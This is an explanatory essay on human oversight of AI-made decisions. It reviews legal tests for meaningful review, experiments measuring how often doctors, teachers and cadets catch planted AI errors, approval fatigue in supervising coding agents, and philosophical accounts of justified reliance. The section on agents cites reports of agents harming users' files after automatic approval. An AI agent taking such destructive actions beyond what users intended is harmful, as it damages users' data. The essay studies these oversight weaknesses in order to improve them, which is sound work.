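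- The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- The reviewer analyses the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
- The reviewer has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Without such a reviewer, the business must tell people about the technology before using it, explain on request how it was used, and generally let them opt out. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They apply to businesses, so they would not cover a public benefits office.

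### One decision, approved in 20 seconds

Suppose the AI drafts a refusal letter because it has mistaken a one-off back payment for part of the claimant's regular wages. A caseworker reads the letter, finds it convincing and approves it after 20 seconds. She is trained to read payslips, could have opened them with one click, and was free to overrule the AI.

| Rule | Probable result | Why |
|---|---|---|
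| AI Act, Article 14 | Pass | The system let her examine the evidence and reverse the refusal |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Unclear | "Necessary support" may or may not include enough time |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fail | She approved the draft without considering the relevant data |
| UK Act of 2025 | Fail | Her involvement was hardly meaningful |
| California's regulations, if a lender made a similar decision | Fail | She did not analyse the other relevant information |

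A fail does not necessarily make the decision unlawful. Under the GDPR, the office would need a law that authorises automated decisions and protects claimants' interests. In the UK, it would have to provide the safeguards required for automated decisions. The claimant could then ask for a person to review her case, and a reviewer who opened the payslips might find the mistake.

The tests in the table concern the reviewer's knowledge, powers and conduct, and none requires her to catch a given share of wrong outputs. If the caseworker spent 20 minutes on the file, opened every payslip and made the same mistake as the AI, her decision would probably pass every test, although the claimant would still lose her benefit. A 20-second approval would fail three of the tests even if the AI's refusal were correct.

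A superficial review may also be difficult to prove. High agreement with the system, which some regulators treat as a warning sign, is weak evidence when the system is accurate. If 2% of drafts are wrong, a perfect reviewer would agree with 98%, and someone who approved everything would agree with 100%. The team that flagged 640 of 10,000 drafts agreed with only 93.6% and still missed a quarter of the errors. Regulators could learn more from records of how long reviewers spent on each file and which documents they opened, if the office kept them.

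### Should the law require measured performance?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state that level in the instructions. The Act has no matching requirement to state how many of the remaining errors human overseers catch. Two benefits offices could buy the same system, give their staff the same training and powers, and document both equally well. If one office caught 150 of 200 wrong drafts and the other caught 20, Articles 14 and 26 would not require either office to find this out.

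The purpose of Article 14 also supports measuring oversight, because oversight must "aim to prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A regulator cannot tell from a job description whether oversight does so. If caseworkers caught 150 of 200 errors planted in their normal work, the office could estimate that they catch 75% of errors of that kind, give or take about six percentage points. Green uses similar reasoning to call for experiments before an agency adopts an algorithm.

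A legal minimum would be harder to design than this suggests. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) cites effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle. A catch rate depends on which errors the tester plants. Staff will find more misspelt names than misread payslips, so an office could improve its score by planting easy mistakes. A reviewer who flags every draft catches 100% of errors, so the law would also have to limit false alarms. For decisions that need judgement, such as whether someone's hardship is exceptional, experts may disagree about which drafts are wrong.

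Another objection is that regular testing would be a burden. A small organisation that makes 50 decisions a month would need a long time to collect useful figures. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) already considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, and regular testing would add to them. Managers might also turn a legal minimum into a target for individual caseworkers, who would then take the blame for a badly designed process.

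Another argument for rules about the reviewer's position and conduct is that they entitle each claimant to have a competent person with the power to change the decision look at the evidence in her case. A performance requirement could not replace this right. An office that catches 90% of wrongful refusals may perform well overall, but that does not help a claimant whose refusal was among the 10% it missed.

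The law could, however, supplement its existing requirements for reviewers with a duty to measure their performance. The objections to a fixed minimum level of performance are strong, but most of them are weaker against a duty to measure. Organisations that make thousands of similar decisions could test their reviewers on realistic errors, then report the catch rate, the false alarm rate and how they chose the errors. Regulators could exempt small organisations and decisions without a clear right answer. They would then have evidence for deciding whether a minimum was feasible, and an office that caught only 20 of 200 errors could no longer use its organisational chart to show that its oversight was adequate.

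## How often do human reviewers catch an AI's errors?

Researchers usually study this by inserting errors into an AI's output and observing how reviewers respond. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of this kind with 44 doctors in Pakistan, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

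The doctors given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three, the drop there was about twice as large.

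The trial shows that wrong advice can mislead doctors who have learned to be critical of it. It does not give a catch rate, because the researchers graded the doctors' reasoning rather than counting the errors the doctors spotted. Every doctor also had access to the AI, so the trial can't show whether those with flawed advice would have done better alone.

### Doctors and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, came closer to measuring a catch rate. They asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Participants read in the instructions that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third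 ten and none of the last ten. The participants' own accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten to 58% on the last ten.

In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right exactly when they rejected its advice. They caught 58% of its errors, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Half of the participants classified each sound themselves before seeing the AI's answer. This group's unaided accuracy did not decline over the experiment, but their final accuracy did, so some of them switched from correct answers to wrong ones.

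Few participants noticed that the AI had become less reliable. Afterwards, 12.5% mentioned it without prompting, and 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes. In the first block, when the AI was working well, participants trusted it too little. They scored 81%, but would have scored 90% by accepting everything it suggested.

The last block was an unusual test because the system failed on every case, which real systems seldom do. The researchers had also mismatched the sound and its picture on the screen as an extra clue that the system was broken, and this may have confused people as well as warned them. A subtler fault might be harder to notice, although doctors in a clinic would know more about the patient.

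Older experiments found similar problems. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, with figures of 82% and 46%.

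Human reviewers missed computers' errors long before language models. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research from 2004 in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases.

### Teaching experts and army cadets

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured both a catch rate and a false alarm rate in *EduPanel*. They recruited 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 educational videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The participants first scored each video alone. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and could revise their own scores. In the instructions, the researchers warned that the AI could be wrong but did not mention that they had altered some of its scores by at least two points.

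In the study, an error counted as caught if an expert rated their agreement with the AI's score at 1 or 2. By this measure, the experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They were better at spotting undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

In the benefits office, 200 of 10,000 drafts are wrong. With a 44% catch rate, caseworkers would find 88 of them and the other 112 would go out. With a 10% false alarm rate, they would also flag 980 correct drafts, so only about one flag in twelve would point to a real error. If they reversed every draft they flagged, 1,092 wrong decisions would go out instead of 200. Caseworkers should therefore check the payslips more closely when they flag a draft, which takes more of their time.

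The experts in Dong and colleagues' study seldom changed their own scores after seeing the AI's. They did so in 21% of instances with a planted error and 17% of those where the AI was right. The researchers infer that experts often recognise a bad output without revising their own rating. An expert who had already scored the video correctly had nothing to revise, so an unchanged score is not necessarily a failure. A caseworker who recognises an error in an AI's draft decision, however, has to change the draft, because otherwise it stands.

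*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the lowest rates of following wrong advice. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture had enough information to check the answer, the public switched to the AI's wrong answer 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjustment for differences such as knowledge of AI.

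Neither figure includes people whose first answer already matched the AI's wrong one. The AI therefore added few errors, but participants did not necessarily catch the rest. The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. Both groups kept their first answer after correct advice in about 45% of all trials, although this figure appears to include people who were right from the start.

### Planted errors and natural ones

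Researchers chose the errors in these experiments, and their choice affects the result. Dong and colleagues kept only errors that experts could verify from the video and on which there was a clear consensus. This made the test fair, but it removed many of the errors that are hardest to catch. Experts also caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of those that moved a score by two points and 55% of those that moved it by four.

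In one of the videos, the narration places the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI flagged this, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. If the AI had made a mistake that required this kind of knowledge to detect, the researchers' screening would have excluded it from the test.

Experiments also plant errors much more often than a good system makes them. Planted errors affected half of the cases in Qazi and colleagues' first trial and 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, compared with 2% of drafts in the benefits office. Reviewers who keep finding errors have a reason to stay alert, so a catch rate for planted errors could be too high. It could also be too low, because a researcher can make a planted error unusually persuasive, and volunteers may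 try less hard than professionals whose decisions affect real people. An office that plants errors in its own work, as auditors sometimes do, faces the same uncertainty.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with scans and, for some, GPT-4's diagnosis, with its mistakes left uncorrected. When GPT-4 gave a single wrong diagnosis, with or without step-by-step reasoning, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in about 25% to 31% of instances. When it listed five possible diagnoses and the first was wrong, they chose the first in 63% to 80% of instances.

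Because these errors were natural, a case that GPT-4 got wrong might also have misled an unaided radiologist, so some of the matching diagnoses may not be due to GPT-4's advice. There were also few errors to study, since GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Wrong AI outputs that reviewers caught or did not follow |
|---|---|---|
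| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Radiologists, from least to most experienced | 20% to 46% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, list of five diagnoses | Radiologists | 20% to 37% |
| Dong and colleagues, teaching videos | People with teaching experience | 44% |
| Schlicker and colleagues, final block of heart sounds | Doctors and final-year students | 58% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, single diagnosis | Radiologists | 69% to 75% |
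| Kahn and colleagues, aircraft | Members of the public | 82% |
| Kahn and colleagues, aircraft | Army cadets | 92% |

The percentages measure slightly different things. The mammogram figures count only correct ratings, whereas a radiologist in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment could reject GPT-4's diagnosis and still give a wrong one. No single catch rate applies to all human reviewers, so an organisation that needs to know its own would have to measure it.

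### When AI help makes review better

AI advice can also help people find errors they would otherwise have missed. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on debt collection cases in Los Angeles. A court can issue a default judgment when the person sued does not respond, but it must first check that the creditor's documents meet a list of legal requirements. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case. The researchers audited 188 granted judgments and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused them.

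Researchers built an assistant that checks each requirement and links its recommendation to exact quotations in the case file. They then trained 66 law students to review cases, half of them with the assistant. The assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time. For example, they caught 17 of 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for more than its original complaint allowed, while unassisted students caught 11.

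The assisted students caught most of the AI's mistakes, though they accepted some that unassisted students would have avoided. They were slightly more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant. The students had up to ten minutes per case, so court staff with four minutes might check fewer of the quotations.

The largest trials come from medicine. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and reduced the work of reading scans by 44%. But when 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

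Sánchez's explanation is that a doctor can easily check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this directly, but it fits the court study, where time savings were largest for requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Combinations tended to fall short of that better performer on decision tasks and on tasks where the AI was better than people, but to exceed it where people were better than the AI.

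This average combines many tasks and ways of dividing the work, so it cannot show whether a particular office should use reviewers. It does suggest that a caseworker who can only offer a second opinion on a draft may make an accurate system worse. She is more useful if she has evidence the AI lacked, such as a payslip it could not read.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers detected a median of 71% of certain cancers unaided, but 39% when they used an AI that failed to mark those cancers. A caseworker may likewise read a draft less carefully because the system has not marked it as doubtful.

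This deference may have little to do with the advice coming from an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. People who are unsure of an answer tend to rely on a source that seems to know more.

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to start from it and adjust too little, an effect called anchoring. A caseworker who opens a draft marked "refused" may look mainly for evidence that supports refusal. With a blank form, she would have to work out the applicant's income herself.

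Self-doubt may explain why some people abandon answers they reached independently. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, participants' confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI. They knew the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, so when they disagreed with it, they may have assumed the mistake was theirs. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results and say it needs further testing.

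A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This fits the "learned carelessness" that Sterz and colleagues describe.

People often miss rare errors even when they are paying attention. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything become quicker to conclude that nothing is there. If this carries over to reading benefits decisions, reducing the AI's error rate from 2% to 0.5% would lower the reviewers' catch rate. Reviewers would still miss fewer errors in total, unless their catch rate fell very sharply, because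 there would be fewer errors to miss.

Using AI may also erode reviewers' skill. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Before their clinics introduced an AI that marks such growths, they found at least one in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate in examinations without the AI was 22.4%. Bainbridge predicted such a decline, but the study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so a change in the patients could also explain it. Nobody yet knows whether such a loss lasts.

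### Approving an agent's next step

An AI coding agent may ask for permission dozens of times in a session, for example to run a command or install a program. People who see many requests tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identify it as a core vulnerability. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, notes that Anthropic introduced an automatic mode for its coding agent Claude Code partly to reduce this fatigue. The study also warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since people may be tired or short of time.

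Many approval requests are hard to judge even with full attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever instructions the file contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they do not show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

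Anthropic's usage data, which the *Singapore Consensus* also describes, show that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be moving from approving each step to supervising the agent's work as a whole. The more frequent interruptions suggest that they are still watching, but don't measure how many harmful actions they miss. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers also know little about whether developers who review an agent's code carefully are as careful when reviewing its actions.

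*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of change over time. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, across 11,429 reviews. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to their latest tenth. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

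Yu and colleagues favour habituation as an explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But the agents received updates during the study, and better code would also earn more approvals and need fewer comments. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that they cannot rule out an improvement. They could have distinguished careless approval from justified trust if they had known which approved changes later caused faults.

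Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, combine several of these mechanisms to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goals while checking each step the agent takes. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, so users turn to shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Their own skills also fade from lack of practice. Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread to future models if developers train them on the responses of inattentive users.

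The position paper draws on separate studies of attention, trust and skill. No study has yet followed the same overseers long enough to observe the whole sequence. The argument is strongest for people who approve every step of fast, varied work, and applies less to those who set an agent a task, leave it alone and then check the result against a clear standard.

### Which remedies work?

Training is a popular remedy, but it has the weakest support. The 20-hour course did not protect the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' first trial, but the trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. The cadets, who had received instruction in AI, resisted wrong advice better than the public, but they had also chosen a military career and were more accurate in the practice rounds (77%, against 52%). Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores but say they cannot prove that training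 made the difference.

Explanations help in some forms and do harm in others. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Those who saw a list of five diagnoses, each with a short justification, were not significantly more accurate than the unaided group. Some of the gain from step-by-step reasoning arose because GPT-4 was right more often in that format. On cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant benefit. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also not noticeably less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis than those who saw a plain answer.

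The quotations in the court study instead direct the reviewer to the evidence. Someone reviewing a refused benefit claim would probably find a link to the payslip more useful than a paragraph about why the claimant's income is too high. A citation can still mislead if the AI quotes one document accurately and overlooks another that contradicts it.

In Schlicker and colleagues' study, requiring people to judge each case before seeing the AI's answer did not help them catch its errors. In the final block, participants who judged first caught 52% of the errors, while those who saw the AI's answer first caught 65%. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Judging first should prevent anchoring, and some earlier experiments found that it helped. Each group had only 24 people and the final block was artificial, so this is not good evidence that judging first does harm. It does show that an independent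 judgement is little use if people then give it up. Judging first may still help to preserve skill, though it takes extra time on each case.

The most promising result so far comes from nudges, which are small changes to how people see a choice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, beside each recommendation, a score and a red, amber or green light based on ratings by three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

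The warning light directs attention to the cases that need it, which addresses the main difficulty of reviewing a mostly reliable system. The trial tested the light and the accuracy figure together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The light's accuracy also depends on the models behind it, which may recognise an error that a researcher planted more easily than one they would have made themselves. A green light on a wrong draft could make a caseworker less careful than having no light.

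For agents, Mitchell and colleagues propose pauses at important steps, displays that help people understand again what the agent is doing, and rotation of overseers before they tire. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard to undo. Yu and colleagues would have a second person inspect some of the work after one reviewer has approved many items in a row. These proposals follow from research on attention, but none of the papers measures how many more errors they would help people catch.

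## What can justify accepting an output that nobody has checked?

People accept most of what machines and colleagues tell them without checking it. A caseworker doesn't test her calculator before adding up a claimant's wages. Some AI outputs will be accepted the same way, because reviewers miss many errors and no office can review everything. Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief, has several accounts of when it is reasonable to accept such outputs. A justified belief can still be false, but it must rest on more than a lucky guess.

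### An instrument, a speaker or something else

If an AI output is like a fuel gauge reading, the user needs grounds for thinking that it depends on the facts, as the gauge's reading depends on how much fuel is in the tank. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) compares several accounts of these grounds. On Keith Lehrer's account, the user must accept that the instrument is trustworthy and be able to answer objections to relying on it. On Ernest Sosa's, the instrument must actually be reliable, and the user must have a rational basis for assuming so, such as repeated good results.

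Freiman objects that these accounts were made for instruments with pointers and lights, and are little help with the content of sentences. A chatbot's past performance is also weaker evidence than an instrument's. A thermometer measures one quantity, so its past readings are good evidence about the next one, but a chatbot answers questions on almost anything, and its answers about cookery are poor evidence about its answers on tax.

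Another approach treats the output as testimony, like a colleague's remark that the office closes early on Friday. Accepting her word is reasonable if she is likely to know and to be sincere. Freiman finds that standard theories also require a speaker to intend to inform, to be answerable for the truth of what she says, and to be someone the listener can trust rather than merely rely on. He argues that AI systems meet none of these conditions. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, reaches a similar conclusion using a weaker condition, which is that informants must believe what they tell people. In his view, current systems imitate human reasoning without understanding or believing anything.

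Some philosophers dispute this, but who is right matters less than it may seem. Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded station announcements "fake testimony", yet she accepts that a passenger can have good grounds for believing one. The danger is that people treat an output as testimony without noticing, because fluent, confident text encourages them to defer to it, as *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out.

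*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) therefore proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for beliefs people acquire from non-human sources that produce statements in ordinary language. Under Freiman's conditions, the output must state something, it must seem to the user like a human statement, and no other person may be directly involved in producing or delivering it.

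These conditions identify the outputs but do not specify when to believe them. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, makes this objection to the category of technology-based belief and suggests looking instead at how the user takes the output. A user who believes exactly what a chatbot's sentence states is treating the chatbot as a speaker, while one who interprets the sentence as a sign of something else is treating the chatbot as an instrument.

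An instrument in this sense can be inaccurate as long as its errors are consistent. The owner of a clock that is always ten minutes fast can still work out the time if she knows about the error. Similarly, a caseworker who knows that the AI counts one-off back payments as regular wages can treat a draft refusal based on high wages as a sign that the file may contain a back payment. But this works only if the AI makes the same mistake consistently and the caseworker has learned the pattern.

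### Computational reliabilism

The most developed account of justified reliance on computers builds on Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. An unreliable machine may make one good cup by luck, but its next cup is less likely to be good than a reliable machine's.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extended it to machine learning. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

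1. A belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.
2. When a user believes an output because an AI system produced it, the system's computation is part of the process that led to the belief.
3. The system is reliable for this task, so it usually gives adequate outputs in the kinds of cases where people use it.
4. The user is therefore justified in accepting its output for this task.

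Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) state a stronger version in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, in which the user is justified in accepting an output if *and only if* the system is reliable for the task. On this version, a convincing but mistaken test report cannot justify accepting the outputs of an unreliable system.

None of the premises requires the user to understand how the system works. Durán and Formanek start from epistemic opacity, which arises when a person does not know all the steps that matter to a result. A large computation has too many steps for anyone to check in a lifetime, even with a complete record. If justification required knowing all the relevant steps, nobody could justifiably believe a weather forecast. Durán adds that showing which internal features led to an output does not establish that the output is true.

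*AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025) describes a dispute over whether people should trust systems they cannot explain. Baron thinks good inductive evidence can be enough, while Fan thinks opacity rules trust out. Robertson considers Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

Evidence of reliability must then come from outside the computation. Durán calls such evidence reliability indicators and sorts them into three types:

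- **Technical performance:** how developers built, tested and maintained the system, and how often it errs.
- **Fit with existing knowledge:** whether it uses sound concepts and draws on relevant expertise. In the benefits office, this would include whether its definition of income matches the regulations.
- **Social scrutiny:** whether other people have tested, debated and tried to replicate its results.

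The indicators vary in strength, and none guarantees reliability alone. Durán and Formanek also require reasons to think that the methods used to establish reliability are themselves reliable. For example, a test that draws its cases with a faulty random number generator is weak evidence of reliability. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

Durán uses an example to show why technical performance is not enough. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a program to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" faces, and reported accuracy of about 95%. When they shuffled the labels and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, so the program had found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that nobody could justifiably call a person a criminal on this basis, because the program ignored all legal and social-scientific knowledge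 about crime.

His conclusion seems right, but it exposes a tension in the theory over whether the indicators are only evidence of reliability or requirements beyond it. If they are only evidence, a program that really did classify 95% of new faces correctly would justify belief, whatever it ignored. This reading is easier to defend, because a pattern with no known connection to crime may well disappear in photographs from another source, which makes the 95% figure poor evidence that the program will classify the next face correctly.

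### Which cases count, and who can see the record?

A system's reliability depends on the range of inputs it is measured over. Buijsman observes in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* that AI systems are typically reliable over a substantial local range but unreliable over all possible inputs, and argues against counting all of them. A benefits system, for example, can be reliable even if it would fail on a claim written in Latin. But the range can also be too narrow. If it contains only the claim being decided, the system is either 100% or 0% reliable, and calling it reliable only means that its output on that claim is correct.

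A sensible range lies between these extremes, but the theory does not determine where. One practical answer is to separate any group of cases for which there is reason to expect a different error rate. Ferrario and colleagues recommend measuring performance for relevant subgroups because good overall figures can hide failures in some of them.

A good record in one place also may not carry over to another. Durán cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. He considers it a success in the United States, though he notes that critics found many claims about it exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis. This disagreement shows that hospitals could not assume the American results would apply to them, though it doesn't prove that Watson was wrong.

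Software updates raise the same problem. A new version may be more accurate on average but worse at something the old one did well. Ferrario and colleagues therefore include version control and telling users about changes among the practices that support reliability.

Users may also have no access to the record. Suppose two offices buy identical, reliable systems. One tests its system thoroughly, and the other relies on a salesperson's promise. According to the stronger version of computational reliabilism, staff in both offices are equally justified in accepting the outputs. But the second office would have accepted them even if its system had been unreliable, so it lacks the rational basis that Sosa requires.

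Another person's word can justify accepting an unchecked output. If a competent auditor tells a caseworker that a system is reliable for ordinary wage claims, she can accept its outputs on those claims without testing the system herself. Her justification then rests partly on the auditor's word, so she has reason to ask whether the auditor is independent of the supplier.

Pritchard raises a more fundamental objection. He argues that a source of knowledge must be not only reliable but also safe, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong. Someone who reflects on the odds can be almost certain that a lottery ticket has lost, but doesn't know it, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently. Reading the result in a respected newspaper does give knowledge. Pritchard considers generative AI reliable but unsafe, since it can easily produce a false answer in surprising circumstances.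 He thinks people can gain knowledge with its help only if they have independent support for its answers.

He also compares generative AI to a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump. This example is less persuasive because a one-in-a-hundred chance of death would put off most people even without the near-failures. Safety also depends on which cases count. A chatbot might easily have been wrong about an obscure medieval treaty, but probably not about the capital of France. The lottery example still shows that a high percentage gives no information about the particular case, which matters when a decision affects one person.

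### Magnus's argument about chatbots

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus asks whether he should believe what he reads in a chat window without independent confirmation. He examines five methods people use to judge claims they find online and argues that chatbots undermine all of them.

- **Authority:** People believe sources with an established reputation for getting things right. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority because it models only language, not the world, and has no concern for truth.
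- **Plausible style:** Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics. Chatbots break this connection because they can produce expert prose whether or not the content is true.
- **Plausible content:** A reader can reject absurd claims. But a plausible claim from a chatbot deserves less credit than one from a sincere person, because the chatbot's wording does not reliably separate assertions from guesses.
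- **Calibration:** People test a source on what they already know, then trust it on the rest. ChatGPT gave Magnus fairly good answers on a well-known argument in the philosophy of science and terrible ones about a closely related thesis.
- **Sampling:** People compare several sources. Asking several chatbots, or the same one repeatedly, adds little, and someone who consults traditional sources as well may not need the chatbot.

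Some of this has dated, because Magnus was writing about chatbots from 2023 and many can now search the web and link to the pages they used. His claim about authority would also count against relying on a thermometer, which has no concern for truth either. That lack of concern is a good reason not to treat a chatbot as a sincere speaker, but it doesn't rule out treating it as an instrument.

The best reply is that users can have independent confirmation that the *system* is reliable without checking each output. Magnus doubts that reliability figures can help because error rates vary with the product, topic, wording and date. That is a good objection to a single figure for all chatbots, but a much weaker one to a figure for one fixed version, tested on a defined task with realistic questions. Magnus concludes that people should not trust chatbots without a reason they can explain clearly,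 and a relevant test record is such a reason. The reply works best for organisations that can fix the version and limit the task. It works less well for people using a chatbot at home, who seldom have a test record for the kind of question they are asking.

Iizuka offers another reply, which is that users can filter what they read. Suppose a share *a* of a system's outputs is true, and the user judges true and false outputs correctly with probability *b*. The probability that an output the user accepts is true is then

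*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If a system is right 60% of the time and its user judges its outputs correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the outputs the user accepts will be right. Iizuka presents this only as a possibility, because nobody knows how well people filter AI outputs.

Experiments suggest that reviewers may filter much less well than this. The experts in Dong and colleagues' study had a 44% catch rate and a 10% false alarm rate. A user who filtered only that well would raise 60% to just 71%. Filtering adds nothing if *b* is 50%.

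### Four cases

The caseworker can accept a calculator's total without understanding its circuits. Its task is narrow, its program doesn't change, and a great many people have used similar devices for work in which errors would have been noticed. She should still check the figures she typed, because even a reliable calculator will give the wrong total if she enters the wrong numbers.

A user has good reason to accept a chatbot's date of 1066 for the Battle of Hastings, since the date appears in countless texts and chatbots seldom get such facts wrong. For a minor siege in the same century, the chatbot may have had few sources, and its success with famous battles is weak evidence that its date is right. Filtering out obvious errors doesn't help much either, because most readers would notice if a chatbot dated Hastings to 1866, but not if it misdated the siege by three years.

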